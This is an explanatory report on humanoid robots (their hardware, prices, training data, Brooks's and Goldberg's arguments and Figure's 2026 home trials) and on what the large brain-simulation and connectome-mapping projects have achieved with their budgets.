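A brain model in a data centre would still need a body to control. Companies already sell humanoid robots for less than a small car, and China shipped more than 40,000 of them in the first half of 2026. But these robots still work on their own mostly in demonstrations or on trial production lines. Robots that run on trained policies are now held back more by lack of skill than by price. A human brain model might bring its own skills, but it would need a sense of touch that nobody has yet built into a robot.

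### How a humanoid works

A humanoid robot has an electric motor at each joint. Unitree, a Chinese company, says its G1 is the world's best-selling humanoid. According to *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026), the G1 is 127 centimetres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and has 23 to 43 motors, depending on the version. It sees with a depth camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and its battery lasts about two hours.

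NEO, a home robot from the American company 1X, is 168 centimetres tall. Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)* lists the maker's figures, which add up to about 75 powered joints, 44 of them in the hands. Its 842 watt-hour battery lasts about four hours, so the robot uses roughly 210 watts on average.

The newest robot policies take in camera images, an instruction in words and the current position of each joint, and output the next short stretch of movement. Developers often start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet, so it can recognise objects such as towels before it learns to handle them. Then they train it on examples of movement, which come from three main sources.

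In remote operation, a person steers the robot through a task, often with a virtual-reality headset, while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. The policy learns from these recordings to predict what the operator would do next. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) notes that remote operation often gives the most relevant data for the robot being steered, but that moving the skill to a different body usually takes extra work.

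A virtual robot can practise in a physics program, where falls do no damage. Some developers also use neural networks to generate plausible video of robots at work. The training data for *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) included about 5,600 hours of simulated and generated examples, nearly three quarters of which came from such a network.

The third source is video of people doing things with their hands. It is the cheapest to collect, but it doesn't record the forces people use or the motor commands a robot would need.

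### Prices and production

Prices fell quickly in 2025 and 2026. The table gives starting prices, converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Robot | Starting price | Price as of |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 yuan (about $1,500) | June 2026 |
| Unitree R1 | 29,900 yuan (about $4,400) | June 2026 |
| Astribot T1, for industry | 89,900 yuan (about $13,000) | June 2026 |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | October 2026 |
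| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Autumn 2026 |
| Tesla Optimus | None published | November 2026 |

Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) gives the R1's price, and ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives those of the Bumi and the T1. The ECNS article also cites figures from Unitree's prospectus that suggest parts were never the main expense. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025. The average cost of making one fell only 15%, from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan (about $9,000). Unitree accepted a smaller margin on each robot, and buyers probably also shifted towards smaller models such as the G1. Larger industrial robots still cost much more. UBTECH's sales of full-size humanoids in 2025 averaged about 760,000 yuan ($110,000) each, including services.

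These prices hardly matter for a robot with a simulated brain. By djbinder's estimate, one hour of computing for the brain model would cost $40,000, as much as two NEOs.

Production figures are less reliable. 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that a Chinese industry group put the country's shipments at more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. An earlier report gave 14,400 for all of 2025, but neither source explained its counting method. Figures for a single company can also differ. Unitree's prospectus says it built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, while Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) gives 6,500 for that year.

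Tesla started making Optimus on its high-volume line in California in October 2026. The line's design capacity is a million robots a year, but Tesla has not published how many robots it has made, as Tesla Mag's *Optimus* points out. 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that output depends on whichever part is slowest to arrive.

### What the robots do on their own

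A robot folding laundry in a video could be running a trained policy, following a fixed script or being controlled remotely by a person. Epoch AI, a research group, excludes most working industrial robots from its assessment of autonomous robots because they follow scripts or human operators.

The best-documented factory job is probably at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02, a humanoid from the American company Figure, placed sheet-metal parts for welding for ten months in 2025. According to BMW's figures, cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, it placed more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one part every 50 seconds for about six hours per working day. This was real work, but only a single task in one place, and BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions for it. UBTECH's robots have sorted, assembled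 and inspected parts on trial production lines.

Homes are harder for humanoid robots. NEO can do basic chores by itself, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. For anything it hasn't learned, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee steers it through a virtual-reality headset, and NEO learns from this. In one of the first press tests, an employee controlled every movement. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

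Tesla has every reason to play down its problems, so its own account of them is also informative. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk said the AI, mechanical design and reliability all need more work, including making sure the robot does not wear out after a month. The hand is the hardest part to design. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and they can't heal as skin does.

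### Brooks's argument about touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that training robots on video of human hands will fail because video leaves out touch. Brooks founded the company that made Baxter, the robot whose arm a cerebellum model controlled in 2021.

Many robotics companies expect robots to learn dexterity from huge collections of examples, as networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text. Brooks replies that in each of those cases engineers first turned the raw signal into a form that kept the important information. Speech software, for example, cuts sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to keep voices intelligible. We have no similar techniques for touch, and no standard way to record a touch,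 store it or play it back to someone else, so nobody knows which parts of the signal a robot would need.

Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. She could still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles, so she had lost only the touch in her fingertips.

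Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. They train policies that map current sensor readings to immediate actions, but people seem to follow a plan, such as finding the match, turning it round and then striking it, and use touch to adjust each step.

Readers raised two good objections under Brooks's essay. One mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Another argued that an algorithm could learn the same tasks from other signals, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks accepted this and said the essay was only about training with ordinary cameras. His claim is therefore narrower than the title suggests, and it might not apply to a company that added good touch sensors.

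Brooks sells warehouse robots on wheels, so doubts about humanoids suit his business. But the essay's other argument, about falls, rests mostly on physics. If a robot doubles in height and keeps the same proportions, its mass grows eightfold, and its legs carry about eight times as much energy when they swing. It also falls twice as far, so its whole body hits the floor with 16 times as much energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot that is walking.

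Designers can avoid some of this by changing the proportions and materials. A G1 scaled up to NEO's height would weigh about 81 kilograms, but NEO weighs 30 and has a soft body. Its low weight and softness make a fall less dangerous, although its near fall at the dishwasher suggests its balance still needs work.

### Goldberg's data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks general-purpose robots will arrive eventually, but not within ten years. He blames a shortage of data, which he estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025). He explains the arithmetic in a podcast interview, A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025).

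Goldberg measures all the data in hours. For a language model, he asks how long a person would need to read or view everything in its training data, counting about two hours for a book. For a large model that handles both text and images, the answer is about 1.2 billion hours. At 250 words a minute, that is equivalent to about 18 trillion words. For a robot, he counts the hours that people have spent steering it. The company Physical Intelligence had collected 10,000 hours in a little under a year. At that rate, matching the language model would take:

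*1,200,000,000 hours ÷ 10,000 hours a year = 120,000 years*

Goldberg rounds this to 100,000. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- A robot needs as many hours of data as a language model. Goldberg thinks it probably needs more, because movement is more complicated than text.
- An hour of steering a robot teaches as much as an hour of reading.
- Companies keep collecting data at the same rate.
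- Only data from real robots counts.

The gap is about as large when measured in tokens, the small units of data that AI models process. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that a large open collection of robot recordings has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text used to train a large language model.

The third assumption is clearly wrong because companies can use more robots, and Goldberg's title is partly a provocation. He gives more attention to the fourth assumption. Simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips, but poorly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software struggles to recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional footage.

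Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for one job, selling them, and collecting data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 200,000 hours of data this way from parcel-sorting machines. He therefore has a commercial interest in this solution, though less obviously in the size of the gap.

### The reply that the gap is closing

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, uses a smaller target of 2 trillion useful tokens, about what the language model Llama 2 learned from. A robot that recorded ten useful tokens a second without stopping would need about 6,300 years. The post allows for robots being useful only a tenth of the time and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. It then assumes 1,000 robots, with ten years of simulated data and ten years of human video for every year of robot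 data:

*70,000 years ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years*

The last two divisions shorten the time too much. One year of robot data plus ten of simulation and ten of video makes 21 years of data, not 100, so the answer should be about 3.3 years. Goldberg's target is about nine times larger, so 1,000 robots would take 30 years to reach it and 10,000 would take three.

Several companies now collect data much faster than Physical Intelligence did. The table compares them by Goldberg's measure, assuming that each Tesla robot practises 20 hours a day.

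| Source of data | Hours a year | Time to reach 1.2 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, people steering robots | 10,000 | 120,000 years |
| Ambi Robotics, parcel sorters at work | About 50,000 | 24,000 years |
| Figure, video of people | About 18 million | 65 years |
| Tesla, a planned 10,000 to 20,000 practice robots | 73 to 146 million | 8 to 16 years |

Figure's number comes from its claim that people add about 35 minutes of new video every second through a phone app and wearable cameras. These hours are not all equally useful. Figure's video has no motor commands or touch, Ambi's robots only handle parcels, and Tesla has not built its practice robots yet. In November 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models* found that developers of leading policies still report only about 10,000 to 20,000 hours of data from real robots.

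If Goldberg is right that a lack of data is the obstacle, money could remove it. Paying people $20 an hour to steer robots for 1.2 billion hours would cost $24 billion, and 100,000 full-time operators would finish in six years. A G1 for each operator would add only $1.35 billion. If Brooks is right that video and joint positions leave out what matters, more hours of them would not help. Goldberg's obstacle is therefore cost-limited, while Brooks's is science-limited until someone works out how to record touch.

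### What the 2026 results show

Figure ran the best recent test of both arguments in September 2026. Its policy, Helix 2.5, controlled a humanoid in 30 homes where Figure had never collected data. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed, using objects it had never seen. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that partial success counted as failure, as did any attempt in which a person stepped in for safety.

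Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%). A policy with the same design and task training, but without the earlier training on video of people, succeeded in about 8%. Helix 2.5 had been trained on all three tasks elsewhere, so the test measured whether its skills carried over to new homes, not whether it could learn new chores.

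Video of people, without any touch data, made the policy more than six times as successful, which is strong evidence against a simple version of Brooks's argument. But the tasks depend little on touch. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who wrote that folding towels needs neither strong wrists nor sensitive fingers, and that an accuracy of one to three centimetres is enough. Figure counted a towel as folded if its corners were within an inch (2.5 centimetres) of each other. Lighting a match or buttoning a shirt would test the argument much better.

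If the 56% success rate is for tidying a whole room with 14 toys, the robot must have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time, since 0.96 multiplied by itself 14 times is about 0.56. A product that tidied 99 rooms out of 100 would have to handle each toy correctly 99.93% of the time, making less than a fiftieth as many mistakes. Figure itself says that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

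Variety of data seems to matter as much as quantity. In 2025, Physical Intelligence retrained its π0.5 policy without the data from robots in many different places. In unfamiliar settings, the robot then followed its instructions in 33% of attempts, down from 94%. The company has also found that human video helps a policy more when the policy has had more earlier training. It reports that when a robot learned to sort eggs by colour, extra robot data stopped helping after about 60% of the dataset unless the policy also learned from human video. This supports the view that larger models will close the gap, at least for tasks that cameras can follow.

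Robots are further along at working reliably in one place than at generalising. An earlier Figure policy ran a logistics job for 200 hours without help, but it had been trained on data from that site. This fits Goldberg's plan of starting with narrow jobs and widening them gradually.

### What a brain model would need from the body

A brain model would largely avoid the gap in training data. If it copied an adult brain well enough, its synapses would already encode the skill of buttoning a shirt, and nobody would have to teach it with a billion hours of examples. But it would be adapted to signals from a human body, whereas a policy learns with the robot's own sensors.

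The table compares those signals with a robot's. Brooks gives the counts for touch, and the other human figures are rounded textbook values.

| Signal | Human body | Current humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | About 1 million nerve fibres from each eye | Cameras with millions of pixels |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors in the hairless skin of each hand, 1,000 of them at each fingertip | Touch sensors in the hands of some models, such as NEO |
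| Position and force | Tens of thousands of stretch sensors in muscles, plus force sensors in tendons | Position, speed and turning force at each joint |
| Balance | About 20,000 nerve fibres from each inner ear | A motion sensor, usually with six readings |
| Internal organs | Heart, lungs, gut, bladder and others | Battery charge and motor temperatures |
| Movement | More than 600 muscles | 23 to about 75 motors |

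If each joint provides three readings, a G1 with 43 motors produces 129 and NEO produces about 225. One human hand has over 130 times as many touch receptors as the G1 has joint readings.

The interface could calculate some of the missing signals. Muscles run across joints, so their length follows from the joint's angle. The biceps pulls on the forearm about four centimetres from the centre of the elbow, so bending the elbow by 90 degrees shortens the muscle by roughly six centimetres. From the robot's elbow angle, the interface could work out how the stretch sensors in a human biceps would fire and send matching spikes to the brain model.

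It could convert movement commands in the other direction, though less neatly. A motor turns a joint both ways, but muscles only pull, so the elbow needs the biceps to bend it and the triceps to straighten it. If both muscles pull at the same distance *r* from the joint, then:

*turning force = r × (biceps force − triceps force)*

A biceps force of 500 newtons with a relaxed triceps produces a turning force of 20 newton-metres at the elbow. A biceps force of 600 newtons against a triceps force of 100 newtons produces the same. The arm moves the same way in both cases, but the elbow is stiffer in the second, which helps when someone is about to catch something heavy. An interface that passed on only the turning force would lose the difference in stiffness. Engineers could recover it by also setting the stiffness of the robot's joint, which many motor controllers allow.

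Signals from organs pose a different problem because the robot has no organs. For instance, the brain adjusts breathing according to the carbon dioxide in the blood. The interface would need a simple model of lungs and blood that responded to the brain's commands, or the brain model might behave as if it were suffocating. For other organs, the interface might only need to send steady signals like those from a healthy, well-fed person.

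Touch can't be calculated this way, because the angle of a finger doesn't show whether a glass is starting to slip, so the robot needs sensors in its skin. Their signals also have to resemble those from the hand's four types of touch receptors, some of which respond to steady pressure and others only to changes. A policy could learn to use 50 crude sensors, but to a brain model the hand would feel mostly numb, and if the model's synapses were fixed, it could not adapt.

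A robot with numb hands could still work. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match, and a brain model with similar hands might do many household jobs, though slowly. It probably could not do fine assembly work.

Remote operation gives a rough idea of how well a simulated brain could control today's robot bodies, because a human brain is controlling the humanoid when a 1X employee steers NEO. The operator understands the task and can learn, yet took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water in the press test. A better interface should improve on that, since the operator had no nerve connection to the robot, saw the room through cameras and probably felt little or nothing through its hands. The test is also about a year old. Engineers could repeat it with each new body, giving the operator as much touch and force feedback as the hardware allows. If a person still couldn't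 button a shirt through the robot, a simulated brain in the same body probably couldn't either, and engineers would know this before anyone paid for a connectome.

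## What large budgets have produced so far

Governments have spent hundreds of millions of euros on simulating whole brains, and smaller sums on mapping them. The best-funded projects have not come closest to a working model of a human brain, which suggests that money is not the main limit. Some much cheaper projects, however, met their own goals.

### Blue Brain

The Blue Brain Project ran at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) from 2005 to the end of 2024, under its founder, Henry Markram. The Swiss federal government funded it, providing roughly 20 million francs a year in its later phase. The first goal was to simulate a rat's neocortical column, a block of about 100,000 neurons (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014, *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*). By 2009 Markram was promising to simulate a human brain within ten years.

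The Blue Brain Project finished with a model of a mouse brain that has 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses, according to its *Press Resources*. That is about 1,260 synapses per neuron, less than half the roughly 3,000 in a real mouse. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* adds that the models represent average tissue rather than any particular brain, and are simpler for less well-known areas.

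The Blue Brain team had to infer the wiring because the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone had imaged in enough detail was about one cubic millimetre. Its software grew artificial neurons and calculated which of them would probably connect. The resulting model therefore fails the minimal standard for an emulation, which requires an accurate connectome. Blue Brain also could not have paid for a mouse connectome, which would have used up more than 300 years of its budget at the prices Wellcome estimated in 2023.

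Blue Brain says it accomplished its mission, which it defined in 2024 as overcoming most of the obstacles to rebuilding brain tissue semi-automatically. By that definition it did, and the team has published the software, the data and around 300 papers. But 2024 was the project's last year, so the team could define the mission to fit what it had already done. The project fell short of Markram's forecast of a simulated human brain, having worked mainly on rodent brains.

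### The Human Brain Project's money

In 2013 Markram took the same idea to a European scale when the European Union chose the Human Brain Project as one of its first two "flagship" research programmes. The project estimated its budget at €1.2 billion in its launch announcement (Human Brain Project, 2013), although most accounts use €1 billion. Markram said the project would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. It ended in September 2023 without doing so, having received €607 million.

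Sources disagree on how much of that total came from the EU. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, describe all of it as EU funding. But the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* says that it includes contributions from partners, and Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million. Under the original plan, as Frégnac and Laurent described it in 2014, the EU would give about €430 million to a core team, and scientists across Europe would raise most of the rest from national funders and other sources.

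| Source | Planned | Received |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | About €430 million | €406 million |
| Partners | About €570 million | About €200 million |
| Total | About €1 billion | €607 million |

The EU paid almost what it had planned, but the partners raised only about a third of what the organisers had hoped for, so the "billion-euro" project received less than a billion euros. The money was split among 155 institutions over ten years, averaging about €390,000 a year each. That is closer to an ordinary research grant than to a large engineering budget, and Zanichelli and colleagues blame this kind of scattered funding for slow progress on emulation.

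### The 2014 letter and the change of aims

In the project's first year, Markram and the two others on its executive committee planned to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce perception, memory and thought. All 18 principal investigators in that part of the project resigned. On 7 July 2014 neuroscientists sent an open letter of protest to the European Commission, and by September more than 750 people had signed it. The signatories pledged to stay out of the partner projects, which were supposed to bring in about half the money. That may be one reason so little of that half arrived.

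Zach Mainen, who helped organise the letter, told Scientific American (*Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*) that the project was a narrow computing effort with no realistic plan for understanding how the brain works. Frégnac and Laurent made the scientific case in more detail, arguing that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and researchers use it to test a precise hypothesis. In 2014 there was no detailed map of the brain's connections, no common format for the databases, and no stated hypothesis for the simulations to test. Both had joined the project, and Laurent signed the letter. They also had an interest in the outcome, since experimental neuroscience was losing its place in the budget.

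Supporters answered that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project and turned out to be wrong. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project, unlike the Human Brain Project, had well-defined goals and mostly technological problems. In a response quoted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, project members said the letter divided the field but acknowledged that the signatories had important concerns. Markram later said that some neuroscientists had not been ready to unite under a single vision.

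The project agreed to mediation by a committee of 27. The committee's recommendations included concrete objectives that the project could reach in the time available, fewer priorities, and the return of cognitive neuroscience. The committee also asked the project to describe its mission accurately to the public. In February 2015 the board of directors voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger one. After that, the main product became EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share brain data, models and computing time.

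### What the project's defenders say it delivered

Pipa and colleagues, the expert panel that assessed the project for the European Commission, judged it very positively. They counted more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 spin-off companies, and praised a three-dimensional atlas of the human brain with more than 200 maps, built from thin slices of donated brains. EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users when the project ended, and the Commission granted another €38 million to develop it until 2026.

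The most practical result may prove to be medical. One group builds a model of an epilepsy patient's brain from scans to help surgeons find where seizures start. A trial of the method began in 2019 and recruited 356 people in 11 French hospitals, but its results were still pending when the panel reported.

These are real achievements, but none of them is a simulated human brain. The panel avoids calling that a failure by describing the project's specific objective as building computing infrastructure for neuroscience, which the project did. The original proposal did describe infrastructure, but it also gave the ultimate aim as emulating "the computational capabilities of the brain". In places the panel goes beyond its brief to praise the project, but it also writes that linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour is still at an early stage.

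Even people inside the project complained that its results did not fit together into a whole. Frégnac, who was still a member in 2023, said that he saw bits of the brain but not the brain. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, doubts that it would have been funded without a ridiculously ambitious goal. If O'Leary is right, the project had to promise so much partly to get the money, and its failure to deliver is weaker evidence of what a budget of that size could achieve with a sensible plan.

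### Two maps of the fly brain

Projects that aimed only to map brains have done better. The first large map of an adult fly brain covered a region about 250 micrometres across, containing roughly a third of the fly's neurons. The map took 12 years and at least $40 million, according to *The Most Complete Brain Map Ever Is Here*.

The FlyWire consortium's map of the whole fruit fly brain, published in 2024, took 33 person-years of proofreading. An earlier map of part of the brain, made at Janelia, took 50. At Janelia's rate, the whole brain would have taken about 150 person-years, so proofreading had become four to five times more efficient.

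Part of the improvement came from better tracing software, and part from how FlyWire organised the work. *Dissemination of FlyWire, A Whole-Brain Connectomics Resource*, a grant summary, says that a three-year award from the US BRAIN Initiative paid for FlyWire's creation. By 2021 its members had proofread only 15% of the neurons. They then opened the work to fly laboratories around the world, whose scientists corrected the neurons they wanted to study. NIMH, the US mental health institute, says this greatly sped up completion.

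BrainFacts' *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome* lists at least eight organisations that contributed to FlyWire, including Google and Amazon, so the project's total cost is hard to state. At Schons's figure of about $100 a neuron, it would be roughly $14 million.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse and a whole fish

MICrONS was harder because the team wanted to record activity and map wiring in the same piece of tissue. It cost $100 million, according to GeekWire, and took more than 150 scientists about seven years. The team showed a mouse video clips while recording 76,000 neurons in its visual cortex, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of that cortex, which contained 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The biologist Francis Crick had called such a map impossible in 1979, according to the Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional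 map of the brain* (2025).

The MICrONS team released its map in April 2025, but the map still needs proofreading. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the programme to improve machine learning by copying the brain's methods. The team has yet to show that the map served this purpose. In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the initiative's director, John Ngai, says that the answer to whether AI can learn from the brain is now "closer to" yes, but he gives no example of an AI system that the map improved. AI made major progress in those years without it.

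The zebrafish project, which has cost more than $10 million since 2019, also pairs recordings of brain activity with a wiring map from the same animal. In March 2025 the researchers published the recordings as a public test in which anyone can try to predict the fish's brain activity from its earlier activity. Proofreading took the most work and slowed the wiring map, which Schons expected in 2026.

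### BRAIN CONNECTS

The next step up is BRAIN CONNECTS, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme that started in 2023 with about $150 million for five years. The NIH hopes to use it to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* describes a ten-year programme whose first half is for developing the methods. The long-term aim is a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain.

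In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the programme's grants, together worth more than $4 million in the previous year, as part of a wider dispute with Harvard University. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that the two teams had planned to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. A whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres and the programme aimed to image a thirtieth of it, so the two teams' share was about 60% of the target. Their collaborators looked for stopgap money and for another university to take over the grant. A federal judge ruled that September that the Harvard cuts were unlawful, but the teams had been building new microscopes, and any gap in funding harms that kind of work.

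The annual budget of the BRAIN Initiative, which funds CONNECTS among other programmes, grew to $680 million by 2023 and fell to $321 million by fiscal 2025, according to The Transmitter. *BRAIN Initiative Surges 33% to $429M as Cures Act Funding Kicks In* (Cummings, 2026) gives $429 million for fiscal 2026. Of that, $195 million came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law whose money for the initiative has now run out. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, and unless Congress replaces that money, the initiative will have about $230 million a year, a third of its 2023 budget.

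CONNECTS was still open to applications at the end of 2026. The NIH updated its latest call for proposals on 21 October, and the next deadline is in February 2027. But a laboratory that applies for a five-year grant can't be confident how much money will be left for the second year.

### Investment in humanoid robots

Private investors have put far more into robot bodies. Figure said in September 2025 that it had over $1 billion in commitments for a funding round that valued the company at $39 billion. Apptronik, a humanoid maker in Texas, raised more than $900 million between early 2025 and early 2026, and Physical Intelligence, which trains robot policies, raised $600 million in November 2025. The three companies together raised about $2.5 billion in roughly a year, nearly four times what the Human Brain Project received in ten years.

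The industry total is larger but uncertain, because Tesla does not report its Optimus spending separately. Company valuations don't measure spending. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion, but most of that was never money the company had to spend.

The spending has clearly made humanoids cheaper and more common, and it has let companies collect training data much faster.

Large budgets have led to less progress on hands. Tesla, which has one of the largest budgets in the industry, still finds them the hardest part of the robot. Investors are also funding robots that run on trained policies, so the makers have little reason to build in the nerve-like signals that a simulated brain would need. More funding will make robot bodies cheaper and sturdier, but it may not provide those signals.

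### Is there a pattern?

These cases suggest that large budgets work when people already have a method and can tell whether they have reached the goal.

| Project | Money | Was there a method at the start? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain | Roughly 20 million francs a year | Not for the real wiring or most of the neurons' properties | Mouse model with inferred wiring |
| Human Brain Project | €607 million | No | No simulated human brain, but an atlas and a research platform |
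| First partial fly map | At least $40 million | Yes, on smaller samples | Finished |
| FlyWire | Perhaps $14 million | Yes | Finished |
| MICrONS | $100 million | Partly | Map released, still being corrected |
| Zebrafish | More than $10 million | Partly | Recordings published, wiring slower |

The Human Brain Project first aimed to simulate a human brain, but it had no method for doing so and made little progress. Its goals later became an atlas and a platform, with 15 numerical targets, and it exceeded nine of them. This is weaker evidence of progress than it appears, because several targets counted users and contributors, and a platform can attract thousands of users without improving anyone's understanding of the brain.

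The zebrafish project is the best exception. Nobody knew how to get a complete recording and a usable scan from the same fish, and the researchers learned how by failing hundreds of times. MICrONS is a partial exception, because its teams had to develop much of their equipment and software along the way. In both cases the money paid for repeated attempts that eventually succeeded. The researchers could tell quickly when an attempt had failed, because the tissue was damaged or the images did not line up. A team with a wrong simulation of a human brain has no such warning, since nobody has a correct one to compare it with.

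This suggests that being able to check the result matters more than knowing the method in advance. It would also explain why the first half of MICrONS went better than the second, because it is much easier to check whether a map covers a cubic millimetre than whether it has contributed anything to AI.

CONNECTS is a different kind of exception. It has a method and a measurable goal, but it may still miss its date because its funding is unreliable. Supporters of the money view can fairly say they have been warning about this.

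Advocates of brain emulation also argue that Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project attempted too much too early. Schons points out in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that researchers now have complete insect wiring maps and much richer recordings, which neither project had when it began. That argument holds for wiring, but a funder who paid for a human brain model today would still face the same gap as Blue Brain, because nobody can yet work out how a mammal's neurons behave from their structure. Schons also cites estimates that the Human Genome Project returned about 140 times its cost to the economy, but that project is a good precedent for mapping a connectome, not for building a working model.

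### Why the pattern may mislead

Six cases chosen after the fact can't prove much, partly because it is easy to call a goal measurable once somebody has met it. Markram's goal sounded measurable enough in 2009, and the team at Fudan University has since met it by neuron count alone, with a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons. The goal was vague only about what would make such a model correct. The six cases may also leave out failed mapping projects, because one that ran out of money halfway would be far less famous than the Human Brain Project.

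Management is the other obvious explanation. The European Commission gave nearly all decision-making power over a huge project to one institution and three scientists, two of whom worked there. Frégnac and Laurent compare it with the EU's other flagship, on graphene, which began at the same time with the same nominal budget. The graphene project's executive board included the leaders of all its sub-projects, and it caused little controversy. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but graphene researchers also had a much better-defined subject.

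Blue Brain is some evidence that management was not the Human Brain Project's only problem. Blue Brain had one director and a steady funder for nearly twenty years, and it also ended without a model based on a brain's real wiring. But Markram founded both projects, so they are not independent tests, and a different director might have spent the same money on mapping the wiring first.

A fairer test would apply the rule to projects whose results are not yet in. The rule predicts that CONNECTS will scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain close to its 2028 date if Congress keeps funding it. It also predicts that Eon Systems will miss its target of emulating a whole mouse brain by early 2028, however much money it raises, because the wiring map and the neurons' properties are still missing. If Eon succeeded, and its model predicted recordings from living mice that its builders had never seen,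 the rule would be wrong and the case for spending more would be much stronger.
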